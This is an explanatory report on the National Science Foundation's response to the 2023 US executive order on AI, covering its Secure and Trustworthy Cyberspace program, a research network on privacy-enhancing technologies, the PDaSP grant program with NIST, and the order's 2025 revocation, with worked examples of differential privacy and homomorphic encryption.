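# The National Science Foundation, its Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace program and the 2023 executive order on AI

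## What the order asked of NSF, and how it was revoked

On 30 October 2023, US President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on artificial intelligence (AI). An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. This one gave most of the large departments tasks with deadlines. The Department of Commerce, for instance, had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing the most powerful AI models. The order gave a smaller set of tasks to the Director of the National Science Foundation (NSF), the agency that funds a large share of the basic research at American universities. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. By then all but one of NSF's deadlines had passed.

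Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC) is NSF's main grant program for cybersecurity and privacy research. *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) does not mention it. The order addressed NSF's Director and named a few of the agency's undertakings, such as the National AI Research Institutes, but it let NSF choose the program for privacy research, so any role for SaTC was the agency's decision. In an NSF statement issued the same day as the order, then-Director Sethuraman Panchanathan said the agency "stands ready to fully implement" the order's actions.

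### NSF and its cybersecurity program

Congress created NSF as an independent agency in 1950. NSF runs no laboratories and works mainly by giving grants to more than 2,000 universities, schools, businesses and other organizations. A grant usually begins with a solicitation, a published call for proposals that sets the topics, budget and rules. Researchers apply through their institutions, and an NSF program officer sends each proposal to outside experts, usually three to ten. The experts judge its intellectual merit (what it could add to knowledge) and its broader impacts (what it could do for society). The program officer then makes a recommendation to a division director, and a grants officer issues the award. Only grants officers can commit NSF's money. NSF receives about 55,000 proposals a year and funds about 11,000, many of them for several years. These figures and steps come from NSF's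 solicitation *Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace (SaTC)*, NSF 24-504.

NSF made the awards that followed the order under this procedure, parts of which have since changed. A staff memo of 1 December 2025 cut the minimum from three outside reviewers to two reviewers, and in some cases only one of the two has to come from outside the agency, as McKenzie reported in *FYI science policy briefs* (2026). In August 2026 NSF released 12 funding notices, together worth over $1.5 billion, under a new approach that matches the length of a grant to the kind of research.

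SaTC is a joint program of five NSF directorates, the large divisions into which the agency groups its fields. They cover computer science, engineering, mathematics and physical sciences, social and economic sciences, and education. The computer science directorate (CISE) receives the proposals and makes the selection. Under NSF 24-504, applicants had to choose one of three designations:

- CORE, the main part of the program, for research on security and privacy.
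- Transition to Practice, for moving results that already work in a laboratory into daily use.
- Education, for research on cybersecurity teaching and training.

A small CORE or Transition to Practice project could receive up to $600,000 over three years, and a medium one up to $1.2 million over four years. Education projects could receive up to $400,000, or $500,000 if a security specialist and an education researcher worked together.

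NSF expected to spend $69 million a year on SaTC under this solicitation and to make about 90 awards, if Congress supplied the money. But its breakdown of 15 education awards, 35 small ones and 25 medium ones adds up to only 75. If the $69 million is the full cost of one year's new awards, 90 is the more plausible total, because 75 awards at their maximum size would cost only $58.5 million.

SaTC covered privacy technology independently of the order. NSF aligned the program's goals with several federal strategies, including a national strategy on privacy-preserving data sharing that the White House had published in March 2023, seven months before the order. The CORE topics include differential privacy, homomorphic encryption and secure multiparty computation, all of which the order also names. A SaTC grant on one of these subjects is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the order had any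 effect. In December 2024, NSF replaced the solicitation with NSF 25-515, which also renamed the program.

### The tasks and their deadlines

The order gave NSF seven tasks of its own and a supporting role in three more. The calendar dates below are counted from 30 October 2023.

| Task | Section | Days | Date | NSF's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) | 5.2(a)(i) | 90 | 28 January 2024 | Lead |
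| Fund a research coordination network on privacy | 9(c)(i) | 120 | 27 February 2024 | Lead, with the Department of Energy |
| Set up a pilot program to train 500 new researchers by 2025 | 5.2(b) | 120 | 27 February 2024 | Support to the Department of Energy |
| Fund and launch at least one Regional Innovation Engine that prioritizes AI | 5.2(a)(ii) | 150 | 28 March 2024 | Lead |
| Engage with agencies on their use of privacy-enhancing technologies | 9(c)(ii) | 240 | 26 June 2024 | Lead |
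| Develop testing environments, such as testbeds, and help make them available | 4.1(a)(ii)(B) | 270 | 26 July 2024 | Support to NIST |
| Write a Global AI Research Agenda | 11(c)(ii) | 365 | 29 October 2024 | Support to the State Department and USAID |
| Establish at least four new National AI Research Institutes | 5.2(a)(iii) | 540 | 22 April 2025 | Lead |
| Use the results of the US-UK PETs Prize Challenge | 9(c)(iii) | none | none | Lead |
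| Prioritize resources for AI education and workforce training | 6(c) | none | none | Lead |

The NAIRR is a shared pool of computing power, data and models for researchers. A Regional Innovation Engine is a large NSF grant to a coalition of organizations in one part of the country. The PETs Prize Challenge was a privacy technology contest that the American and British governments had already held. NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, is the Commerce Department agency that writes technical standards, and USAID was the U.S. government's foreign aid agency. The order also gave the Director of NSF a seat on a new White House AI Council, which was to coordinate the agencies' work.

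Some of the tasks bound the agency much more firmly than others. An outsider can check whether NSF launched a pilot, funded a network or established four institutes, but it is much harder to judge when NSF had done enough to "engage with agencies" about privacy technology. Under the same paragraph, the Director had to favor research that would help agencies adopt such technology, but only "where feasible and appropriate". The instruction on the prize challenge was looser still, requiring only that the results inform NSF's approach.

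The order required NIST to develop testbeds "in coordination with" the Secretary of Energy and the Director of NSF. It defined a testbed as a facility or mechanism for "rigorous, transparent, and replicable testing of tools and technologies", including AI and privacy technology. The clause did not specify the number of testbeds, their budget or how the agencies should divide the work, so NSF could satisfy it with a large program or a few meetings.

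The order's short deadlines limited how much new work it could start. NSF tries to tell applicants whether it will fund them within six months of receiving a proposal. A deadline of 90, 120 or 150 days left no room to write a new solicitation, wait for proposals and review them in the ordinary way. For the NAIRR pilot, the privacy network and the Engine, NSF very likely had to build on plans and proposals it already had, or find a quicker route to an award. The order's wording also suggests that it relied on existing work. The NAIRR pilot had to follow the past recommendations of a task force, which had delivered its final report earlier in 2023. The new institutes were to join 25 that NSF already funded, and the money for AI education was to flow "through existing programs".

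The order also provided no money, because a president cannot appropriate funds. Section 13 made the whole order "subject to the availability of appropriations", so NSF had to pay for its tasks out of the budget Congress gave it, which left less for its other work. The same section ruled out lawsuits to enforce the order, so a researcher who thought NSF had neglected the privacy network could not have sued the agency under the order.

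The privacy network was to be a research coordination network (RCN), a type of NSF grant that pays for researchers to meet, share results and plan work together, but not for the research itself. Under the order, privacy researchers would use the network to share information, coordinate and collaborate, and develop standards for their field. The order also directed NSF to use the network in its dealings with other agencies.

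### What the order meant by privacy-enhancing technologies

The order's definition of a privacy-enhancing technology (PET) is broad. It takes in any software, hardware, process or other "technological means of mitigating privacy risks arising from data processing". Seven examples follow:

- Secure multiparty computation lets several parties compute a joint result without showing one another their data.
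- Homomorphic encryption allows calculations on data that stay encrypted throughout.
- A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else.
- Federated learning trains an AI model on data that remain where they are, for example on phones or in hospitals, and only updates to the model travel.
- A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a processor that other software on the machine cannot read.
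- Synthetic-data tools produce artificial records with the same statistical patterns as real ones.
- Differential privacy limits how much the published result of an analysis can reveal about any one person.

These techniques guard against different dangers, and a user may need more than one. For example, two hospitals can use secure multiparty computation to count their combined patients with a rare disease without exchanging records. But if they publish the total every week, and it rises by one in the week when a certain patient is admitted, anyone who knows about the admission can guess the diagnosis. Differential privacy addresses this second danger, in which the published total reveals private information even though the computation was secure.

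The order described a "differential-privacy guarantee" in words only, as protection that allows the sharing of information about a group while "provably limiting" the disclosure of information about its members. The mathematical definition makes the word "provably" exact. Let M be a method of analysis that includes some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ only in the data of one person. M satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

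Pr(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)

Changing one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely as before. ε (epsilon) measures the possible loss of privacy. At ε = 0, privacy is perfect but the result is useless, because it cannot depend on anybody's data. Larger values allow more accurate results but protect each person less.

Randomized response, an old technique for surveys on sensitive subjects, shows how this works. An interviewer asks a yes-or-no question, such as whether the person has ever cheated on taxes. The person secretly tosses a coin before answering. They answer truthfully if it lands heads, but if it lands tails they toss again and say "yes" for heads or "no" for tails. Someone whose true answer is yes will say "yes" with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4. Someone whose true answer is no will say "yes" only if the first toss is tails and the second is heads,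 which has probability 1/4. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, and the answer "no" gives the same ratio in reverse. So e^ε = 3, and ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

A "yes" therefore does not prove that the person cheated. It can at most triple an observer's prior odds that they did. If the observer knew that 30 percent of the population had cheated, a "yes" would raise the estimate for this person from 30 to about 56 percent.

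The survey can still estimate the share of the population that has cheated. If that share is p, the expected share of "yes" answers is 1/4 + p/2. When 400 of 1,000 people say "yes", the best estimate of p is 2 × (0.40 − 0.25), or 30 percent. However, the random answers roughly double the margin of error. If everyone could be trusted to answer honestly, about 220 people would give as good an estimate as these 1,000.

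Asking the same question again weakens the guarantee. If the person tosses new coins for the second answer, the ratio for two "yes" answers is 3 × 3 = 9, and ε doubles to about 2.2. An agency that publishes many statistics from the same records has this problem on a large scale and must decide how much total privacy loss to accept. The formula can't be used to determine how small ε should be. The order assigned that practical question to NIST, which had until 29 October 2024 to write guidelines to help agencies evaluate claims of differential privacy.

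### The revocation

The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the AI order in one line, item (ggg) in a list of 78 Biden-era orders and memoranda. The opening section gives reasons for the list as a whole; it focuses on diversity programs, border policy and climate policy and does not mention AI. The order also directed the heads of the White House domestic policy and economic councils to review everything that agencies had done under the 78 documents and to "rescind, replace, or amend" it as appropriate.

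A second order followed three days later and dealt with AI alone. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) sets a new policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Section 5 requires three presidential advisers, responsible for science and technology, for AI and crypto, and for national security, to review all policies, regulations and "other actions" that agencies had taken under the revoked Biden order. Together with the agencies, they must identify any that conflict with the new policy or stand in its way. The head of each agency must then suspend, revise or rescind those actions, or propose to do so, "as appropriate and consistent with applicable law". If that takes time, the agency must meanwhile grant whatever exemptions the existing rules allow.

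The phrase "other actions" is broad enough to bring a grant that NSF made because of the Biden order under review. But an agency had to act on a grant only if it conflicted with the goal of American leadership in AI, and a network of privacy researchers or a pool of computers for universities does not obviously do so. The reporting rules for AI companies were a far more natural target.

The revocation had no automatic effect on grants that NSF had already awarded. The Biden order had directed NSF to spend money on certain things, but the legal basis for the spending was the act of 1950 and yearly appropriations from Congress. The terms of each award are set out in the award notice, the budget, the proposal and the conditions that NSF attaches. None of these lapsed on 20 January 2025, so a university with such a grant could go on working and drawing its money. Continuing grants were more exposed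 to a change of priorities than standard grants. NSF commits the full sum of a standard grant at the start, but it pays a continuing grant in installments and decides on each as it comes due, so it can end support early without formally canceling the grant. NSF 24-504 provided for both kinds.

The same holds for whole programs. Both of Trump's orders state that they do not impair the authority an agency has by law, and NSF's authority to run SaTC came from Congress. The program therefore did not depend on Biden's order and lost no legal authority when Trump revoked it. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026), published in April 2026, fifteen months after the revocation, still listed SaTC among the agency-wide investments.

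The revocation on 20 January 2025 ended NSF's obligation to carry out the order's tasks. This made little difference to most of them, because their deadlines had already passed. But the four new AI institutes were not due until 22 April 2025, 92 days after the revocation, so NSF was now free to establish all of them, establish fewer or drop the plan. The tasks on AI education and the prize challenge also ceased to be required, and they had never had deadlines against which to measure NSF's progress.

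After January 2025, the main threat to NSF grants came from outside the two AI orders. FedScoop's *Records show White House, DOGE involvement in National Science Foundation grant terminations* (2026) describes federal records in which the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the second Trump administration's cost-cutting team, initiated terminations across NSF. The records also indicate that the White House marked awards for cutting. In May 2026 the White House budget office (OMB) proposed to let agencies end an active grant at any time on the grounds that priorities had changed. *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* (Knott, 2026) and *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* (van Deelen, 2026) report that NSF planned to adopt similar rules but dropped the plan in November. The reprieve may be temporary, because the block on the OMB rule depends on a continuing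 resolution, a stopgap spending law, as AIP's *The Week of Nov 23, 2026* (2026) notes. Under such a rule, a grant that came out of the Biden order would face the same risk as any other NSF grant.

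## The research network on privacy-enhancing technologies

On 26 February 2024, one day before the executive order's deadline, NSF and the Department of Energy announced a research coordination network (RCN) on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs). They chose the education foundation of the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) to lead it. FPF is a nonprofit in Washington that brings companies, academics and officials together on data policy. NSF described the network as both "fulfilling a mandate" from the order and a step toward the recommendations of the White House's March 2023 strategy on privacy-preserving data sharing.

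Years before the order, NSF gave the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) $300,000 over two years for a research coordination network that linked academic privacy researchers with industry. NSF did not explain in its 2024 announcement how it had selected FPF, but an organization that had already run such a network was an obvious choice for an agency that the order had given 120 days to act. The order also brought in the Energy Department. The announcement does not indicate whether NSF would have funded a second network without the order.

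### The money, the dates and the link to SaTC

Neither agency announced an amount. The Department of Energy's *NSF and DOE Establish a Research Coordination Network* (2024) is almost word for word the same as NSF's announcement. FPF's publications give the award numbers, 2413978 for NSF and DE-SC0024884 for Energy, but not the amounts. The best evidence on the amounts is Granted AI's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*, a profile that draws on the government's spending database. It lists only one Energy award to the foundation, for $209,912, which is almost certainly the one for the network. For NSF it gives only a total of $2,608,473 for ten awards, so NSF's award for the network could be any amount below that.

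The Energy grant averages about $70,000 a year over three years, less than 1 percent of the foundation's 2023 revenue of $9.12 million, according to ProPublica's *Fpf Education And Innovation Foundation*.

The start dates are also uncertain. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Launches Effort to Advance Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2024), the project's leader described the launch on 9 July 2024 as the official start of a three-year project, and FPF gives June 2027 as its end. So the funding period probably began around July 2024, more than four months after the deadline. If so, NSF met the deadline by deciding to fund the network, which started later.

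The network has no established link to SaTC. Neither NSF nor FPF named the program or the program officer behind award 2413978 when they announced it. Dilma DaSilva, the NSF official who commented on the award, was then acting head of CISE, the directorate that manages SaTC, but CISE has many other programs. SaTC's interest in PETs does not show that it paid for this network either.

### How the network works

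FPF divided the network into two groups. An expert group consists of scholars and practitioners who develop or use PETs. A smaller sub-group of privacy commissioners and other regulatory experts is supposed to respond to the expert group's work and find ways around legal obstacles. A steering committee leads the project. At first it had seven members. Three were from FPF, including the principal investigator, John Verdi, then FPF's senior vice president for policy. The other four were Annie Antón of Georgia Tech, Margaret Hu of William & Mary Law School, Khaled El Emam of the University of Ottawa and Caroline Louveaux, the chief privacy officer of Mastercard.

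The Future of Privacy Forum's *Connecting Experts to Make Privacy-Enhancing Tech and AI Work for Everyone* describes the two-part launch on 9 July 2024, which began with an online meeting of more than 40 experts. They found it hard to agree on a list of what counts as a privacy-enhancing technology (PET), and some proposed a set of questions to ask about each use instead. They most often asked policymakers for clearer rules, for example on when the law treats data as anonymous after a company has applied a PET. Some thought regulators could answer only by looking at specific cases. Others replied that no company wants to "go first" and suggested using general examples that would represent many companies.

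Later that day a smaller group met White House officials in the Eisenhower Executive Office Building. Hal Finkel of the Energy Department and Greg Hager, then the head of CISE, spoke for the two funders. Participants raised concerns about the cost of running PETs and a possible conflict with fairness, because an auditor checking whether an AI system discriminates may need the data that a PET hides.

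FPF planned regular meetings of both groups and a joint working session in Washington about 18 months after the launch, around January 2026. Its main public event so far was a workshop with the Mozilla Foundation in Washington on 25 April 2025. Two companies presented PETs they had tried, and FPF published a short account of the discussion and an issue brief on each case. It published a third brief in June 2026. FPF's list of the network's publications that month had no report of a joint session with regulators.

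### Checking for fraud without revealing the account number

Mastercard's case, which Louveaux presented at the workshop, is the most developed of the three. A bank about to send money abroad may want to know whether institutions in other countries consider the receiving account a fraud risk. In the usual procedure, it sends them the account's international number (IBAN). They store the number, check it against their records, work out whether its risk score is above a limit and send back the number with the result. This can conflict with laws on data transfers, data protection and bank secrecy. It can also harm the account holder, because everyone who receives the question learns that somebody suspects the account.

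The Future of Privacy Forum's *Preventing Financial Fraud Across Different Jurisdictions with Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes Mastercard's solution, which lets the other institutions check the number without seeing it. Fully homomorphic encryption can turn the encrypted forms of two numbers, a and b, into the encrypted form of a + b or a × b without revealing a or b. Addition and multiplication together are enough for any computation on digital data.

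A toy example shows how this can answer a yes-or-no question. Suppose account numbers have three binary digits, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and a foreign bank has flagged account 101. The bank computes

x₁ × (1 − x₂) × x₃

This equals 1 for account 101 and 0 for every other account. If the bank has also flagged account 110, it computes x₁ × x₂ × (1 − x₃) and adds the two results. The sum is 1 if the account is on the list and 0 if it is not. The bank does all of this with encrypted digits, so it gets an encrypted 1 or 0 that it cannot read. A real IBAN has up to 34 characters and real lists are long, so a working system needs more efficient formulas, but the principle is the same.

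Mastercard's procedure has five steps:

1. The inquiring institution encrypts the IBAN with its public key and sends it to a central hub.
2. The hub passes the encrypted query to all the other institutions, which compare it with their own records.
3. Each institution returns an encrypted answer, true or false, and its records stay where they are.
4. The hub combines the answers into one, which is still encrypted.
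5. The inquiring institution decrypts the combined answer with its private key.

The inquirer learns only that some institution has flagged the account, not which one, as long as the hub operates properly. Each answer is encrypted for the inquirer, so a hub that forwarded the answers one by one would reveal which institution had raised the flag. The query exists for at most two minutes.

Mastercard also had the system assessed against the laws of four countries. FPF took this analysis from a report by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which ran the trial. The analysis is based partly on advice from Mastercard's outside lawyers.

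| Country | What the encryption changed | What remained |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | It helps Mastercard justify processing the data and meet security duties | An answer that reveals who banks where would probably breach bank secrecy |
| India | It reduces the amount of confidential information that banks share | Payment data may be stored only in India, and it is unclear whether an Indian bank may send an encrypted query abroad |
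| United Kingdom | It helps Mastercard show that it limits the risk to individuals | The duty of confidentiality still applies, and Mastercard must still assess the risk of transfers |
| United States | Nothing material | No obstacle, since the law already allows data sharing against fraud |

Encryption made it easier for Mastercard to argue that it was handling data carefully, but it removed few legal duties and made no real difference in the United States. Duality, whose encryption platform Mastercard used, describes the results more favorably, quoting IMDA as finding "a positive impact" in all four countries (Duality, 2024).

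The trial was a proof of concept with synthetic data. FPF reports no figures for speed, accuracy or fraud prevented, and it calls the technique slow and difficult to implement. Specialized hardware for protecting the encryption keys does not yet exist. Each new kind of question would need its own development work. A customer whose payment fails could not learn why, and so could not correct a mistake in the underlying records. FPF illustrates the possible savings with European card fraud figures, but these are a poor guide to the savings from a system that checks bank account numbers.

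Duality published its account of the trial in February 2024, five months before the network launched, so the network helped publicize and discuss the trial but did not produce it.

### Two cases of differential privacy

The second workshop case came from Oblivious, a privacy technology company, and an unnamed insurer. Many privacy laws require companies to erase personal data after a certain time or when a customer asks. An insurer that does so loses the history it uses to predict claims. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Differential Privacy for End-of-Life Data* (2025) describes a scheme in which a script regularly calculates a fixed set of statistics, adds random noise to satisfy differential privacy, and saves the results. The insurer then deletes the original records.

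The insurer has to choose ε, the limit on privacy loss, before it deletes anything, because nobody can go back to the records afterward. The interval between snapshots also affects the total privacy loss. With annual snapshots at ε = 0.5, a customer whose records stay on file for six years appears in six snapshots, for a total ε of 3. FPF does not report which value the insurer chose. Regulators have yet to settle whether a company that keeps such statistics has really deleted the data. The published text looks unfinished, since its list of interested parties consists of the editors' own queries, beginning with "Can we name the insurance company involved in this?"

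The Future of Privacy Forum's *Measuring Digital Literacy with Telemetry Data Using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes a Microsoft project in which company employees and three academics estimated digital skills by zip code from records of which programs people ran on Windows computers. One index covered common software such as browsers and email, and the other covered advanced tools for design and programming. The team added noise before releasing the figures, with a total ε of 4.1. At that setting, differential privacy allows one contributor's data to make a result up to e^4.1, or about 60, times as likely, compared with 3 times in the coin-toss survey. This is an upper limit, and the actual privacy loss may be much smaller, but it shows how much freedom a team has when no law or standard sets ε. FPF also acknowledges that the computer owners did not give the informed consent that research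 on people normally requires.

### Information, research and standards

The network has clearly served the first of the order's three purposes, sharing information. The workshop brought companies together with outside experts, and the briefs make their experience available to others.

There is much less evidence of joint research. Mastercard completed its trial before the launch, and Microsoft collected its data between October 2022 and March 2023, before Biden signed the order. FPF has not published a standard either. Guidance on ε is the obvious candidate for one, since both differential privacy briefs identify the lack of such guidance as a problem.

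NSF funds technical work separately from the RCN, through a program called PDaSP that has put more than $10 million into ten projects. The case for a network is that legal barriers and lack of know-how hold PETs back as much as the technology does. For example, the Reserve Bank of India could settle by letter whether India's payment data rules allow a bank to send an encrypted query abroad, which no improvement in encryption could do.

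According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *PETs Workshop Proceedings* (2025), participants in the April 2025 workshop similarly complained that unclear rules force companies to rely on best practice and trust. But they also named high costs and weak incentives, which legal clarity would only partly solve. FPF had assembled the group to discuss law and policy, so its members were likely to emphasize legal obstacles.

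The regulators' sub-group is best placed to remove those obstacles, but it has published no answers to legal questions. The Microsoft brief lists questions for regulators, such as whether the project complies with the law in their jurisdiction, but includes no replies. FPF also left in a drafting note to add a sentence on how to cite the document. So two years into its three-year project, the network had described the legal problem well but had not visibly reduced it.

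### After January 2025

The network continued after Trump revoked the order. The workshop took place three months later. In June 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) still credited both grants, gave June 2027 as the end date and was recruiting for both groups. There is no public sign that either agency canceled or paused its grant, though a smaller change, such as a reduced or delayed payment, would not show up in FPF's credits.

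The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) changed how it described the award. The headline of its original announcement, *FPF Awarded NSF and DOE Grants to Advance White House Executive Order*, named the order and was still online in August 2024. The later version, *FPF Awarded DOE and NSF Grants to Advance Privacy Enhancing Technologies & AI*, leaves out the order. It also quotes DaSilva as saying the work helps society "to benefit" from data, where NSF's text has "to benefit equitably". The revocation and the new administration's hostility to diversity programs would explain both edits, but FPF has given no date or reason for them.

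In March 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) still listed Verdi as the network's principal investigator. By June FPF's chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, had taken over and Verdi was no longer on the steering committee. FPF did not explain the change on the network's page, and nothing connects it to the revocation more than a year earlier.

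## Putting privacy technologies into use: the joint program with NIST

NSF gave the research network a small grant for meetings. Its larger response to the order's privacy section was a grant program, Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP), with a planned budget of $23 million. The order had given NSF 240 days to engage with other agencies on privacy-enhancing technologies (PETs) and directed it to favor research that would help those agencies adopt PETs. NSF posted the PDaSP solicitation on 26 June 2024, the 240th day.

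The next day NSF announced that PDaSP "answers mandates of the AI EO" (the executive order). In the solicitation, *Privacy-Preserving Data Sharing in Practice (PDaSP)* (2024), NSF called the program's goals "aligned with" the order but also gave a second reason, the White House strategy of March 2023. That strategy had already urged agencies to "accelerate transition to practice" through applied research, shared tools and testbeds, and PDaSP follows that list closely. James Joshi, one of the three NSF officials in charge of the program, planned to cover the "related earlier efforts that led to it" at a NIST workshop that September, according to the abstract of the talk, *NSF PDaSP* (2024). So the idea probably did not come from the order, though the order very likely determined the timing, since NSF posted the solicitation on the last permitted day.

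### Three tracks and four partners

NSF mostly funds basic research, but PDaSP applicants had to explain in a separate section why their project was not basic research. They could apply in one of three tracks.

| Track | Aim | Budget per project | Maximum length | Awards planned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Make one technique, or a combination, ready for a specific use | $500,000 to $1 million | 2 years | Up to 12 |
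| 2 | Build a complete system that protects data from end to end | $1 million to $1.5 million | 3 years | Up to 7 |
| 3 | Build easy-to-use tools and testbeds | $500,000 to $1.5 million | 3 years | Up to 7 |

One of NSF's examples for Track 1 was combining secure multiparty computation with differential privacy so that several organizations could train a fraud detector together.

Two companies and two federal agencies joined as partners:

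- Intel offered money, mainly for Track 2, and access to machines for confidential computing, which means processing data inside a secure enclave.
- VMware, a software company that Broadcom had bought in 2023, offered money mainly for Tracks 2 and 3.
- The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) offered to co-fund projects in Tracks 1 and 2 on sharing data about how people drive, walk and cycle in real traffic. It required grantees to match at least 20 percent of its share, in equipment, data or labor if they wished.
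- NIST, the standards agency, offered its testbed software and the chance to work with its staff, but no money.

Outside experts reviewed the proposals first. The companies could not join or observe the review panels, but NSF could invite the agencies to observe. NSF could then show each partner proposals that matched its interests, along with the reviews but not the reviewers' names. The partners commented, and NSF made the final decision. A partner that wanted to co-fund a project transferred its money to NSF, which issued the grant.

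These rules kept the companies out of the scientific review but gave them some influence over the research subjects. Intel makes processors with secure enclaves, so a Track 2 proposal that relied on enclaves had a second possible source of funding. No company could gain exclusive rights to the results, because grantees had to dedicate their inventions to the public and release their software under an open-source license.

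### SaTC's staff and its lost designation

The directorate for technology, innovation and partnerships (TIP) led PDaSP, but SaTC helped run it. NSF's *PDaSP* (2024), the slides for an information session on 23 July 2024, names SaTC beside TIP as one of the units behind the program. It lists one program director from TIP and two, Anna Squicciarini and Cliff Wang, from SaTC and its home division in CISE. NSF wrote in the solicitation that SaTC had long funded privacy research and that PDaSP would help put the results into use.

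No comparable evidence shows that SaTC contributed money. NSF's public records of PDaSP grants, such as the entry for a project on auditing AI models, assign the funding to PDaSP and list it under TIP's programs. CISE may still have paid a share, because the solicitation includes funding codes for both CISE and TIP.

Until December 2024, SaTC had its own designation, Transition to Practice, for proposals to move research from the laboratory into daily use. NSF removed it in the program's new solicitation, *Security, Privacy, and Trust in Cyberspace (SaTC 2.0)*, and advised researchers with such proposals to consider TIP programs such as PDaSP instead.

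PDaSP was a poor replacement. It covers only the private sharing and analysis of data, while Transition to Practice was open to all of cybersecurity, including malware detection. PDaSP's only deadline, 27 September 2024, had already passed when NSF published the advice. SaTC 2.0 is still the current solicitation, so NSF continues to point researchers to a program that accepts no proposals. Researchers would have to try one of TIP's other programs.

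### NIST's testbed for learning from separate genomes

NSF wrote in the solicitation that the order "tasks NSF" with developing testbeds. This overstates NSF's role, which was to support NIST. NSF described the arrangement more accurately in its July slides, where it quoted the clause together with the duty to coordinate.

NIST was already building a testbed for PETs when NSF posted the solicitation. NIST chose federated learning as the technique and genetics as the first subject. It describes the model problem as predicting a person's traits from their genes when the data are held in separate "silos", such as several hospitals that cannot pool their records. The testbed's software can run on a researcher's own computer or in a cloud environment that simulates a central server connected to the silos.

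Federated learning in such a setup normally works like this:

1. The server sends the same initial model to every silo.
2. Each silo trains the model on its own genomes, which changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions.
3. Each silo returns its new weights and keeps the genomes.
4. The server averages the weights and gives larger silos more influence. If silo k holds n_k of the n genomes and returns the weight w_k, the new weight is the sum of (n_k/n) × w_k over all silos.
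5. The server sends out the averaged model, and the cycle repeats until the predictions stop improving.

The genomes never leave their silos, but the weights can still reveal information about them. NIST therefore planned two kinds of protection. The first, input privacy, hides what each silo contributes during training. A common method adds random numbers that cancel out. Suppose three silos of equal size have computed 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 for one weight. They agree on secret masks of 3, −5 and 2, which add up to zero, and send 3.2, −4.5 and 2.8. The server adds these to get 1.5 and divides by three, which gives the correct average of 0.5 without showing the server any silo's true number. Real systems draw the masks at random from a very wide range, so that a masked number by itself reveals nothing.

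Output privacy protects people after a model has been trained. An attacker may be able to tell from the model's behavior whether a particular person's genome was in the training data. If all the genomes came from patients with one disease, this reveals the person's diagnosis. Differential privacy reduces this risk by adding noise during training, which makes the model somewhat less accurate.

A testbed lets researchers measure the drawbacks of privacy technologies under identical conditions. NSF invited PDaSP grantees to extend NIST's testbed with new components and with datasets from fields other than genetics, and to study its privacy, security, speed and accuracy.

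Section 9(b) of the order gave NIST a related task, with a deadline of 29 October 2024, to write guidelines for evaluating claims of differential privacy. NIST published a draft in December 2023 and the final version, Special Publication 800-226, in March 2025. That was more than four months after the deadline and six weeks after the order was revoked, so NIST was no longer obliged to finish the work.

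The guidelines discuss the unit of privacy, meaning what a guarantee covers. A hospital might promise ε = 1 for each visit. A patient with six visits then has a total ε of up to 6, which is a far weaker promise than ε = 1 for each patient. The guidelines have not settled which value of ε is small enough, the gap that the Future of Privacy Forum's briefs identify.

### Other agencies and the prize challenge

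The order directed NSF to find out what agencies were already doing with PETs and where else they could use them. Through PDaSP, NSF worked with two agencies, and only FHWA brought its own data, which it wanted to share more safely. The other known contact is the Future of Privacy Forum's meeting with White House officials on 9 July 2024, 13 days after the deadline. NSF has not published a survey of agencies' work on PETs. It may have consulted agencies privately, but the public evidence shows a narrow effort for a government with hundreds of them.

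NSF also had to draw on the results of the US-UK PETs Prize Challenge. In one track, teams built federated learning systems to forecast a person's risk of infection. NIST reports that they used artificial data on a simulated population, created by the University of Virginia, and that the American teams could consult staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. PDaSP funds the same kind of technology, and several of its grantees use federated learning. But NSF did not mention the contest in the solicitation, and researchers had worked on federated learning for years before it, so the overlap is weak evidence that the results influenced the program.

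### Ten projects instead of 26

Proposals were due on 27 September 2024. NSF aimed to decide on them within six months, by late March 2025, and Trump revoked the order partway through that period. NSF still gave $10.4 million to ten teams. It had planned to spend $23 million on up to 26 awards.

The announcement is undated but probably appeared around September or October 2025. The program's website, which the USC Information Sciences Institute (2025) runs, dates from 25 September, and several grants started on 1 October.

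In June 2024 NSF had written that PDaSP answered the order's mandates by prioritizing "research, development and availability of testing environments". In the announcement it credited the program with nearly the same priorities, reusing some of the wording, but did not mention the order. It added that the investments would help position the United States as "a global leader in AI", which matches the policy of Trump's own AI order.

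The USC Information Sciences Institute's *Projects* (2025) lists all ten.

| Track | Lead institutions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | MIT | Secure computation throughout the life of a dataset |
| 1 | Illinois (Urbana-Champaign) | Secure multiparty computation for detecting network intrusions |
| 2 | Connecticut, Washington, Illinois Tech, Iowa State | Sharing of transportation data |
| 2 | Yale | Confidential analysis of genomes |
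| 2 | Vanderbilt, Washington University, Virginia Tech | Audits of AI models for privacy violations |
| 2 | Pennsylvania | A trusted system for exchanging data |
| 3 | Cornell | Federated learning for dairy farms |
| 3 | Massachusetts (Amherst), Virginia Tech, Minnesota | A testbed for federated learning |
| 3 | Harvard | Machine learning with differential privacy |
| 3 | Southern California | A testbed for privacy technologies in general |

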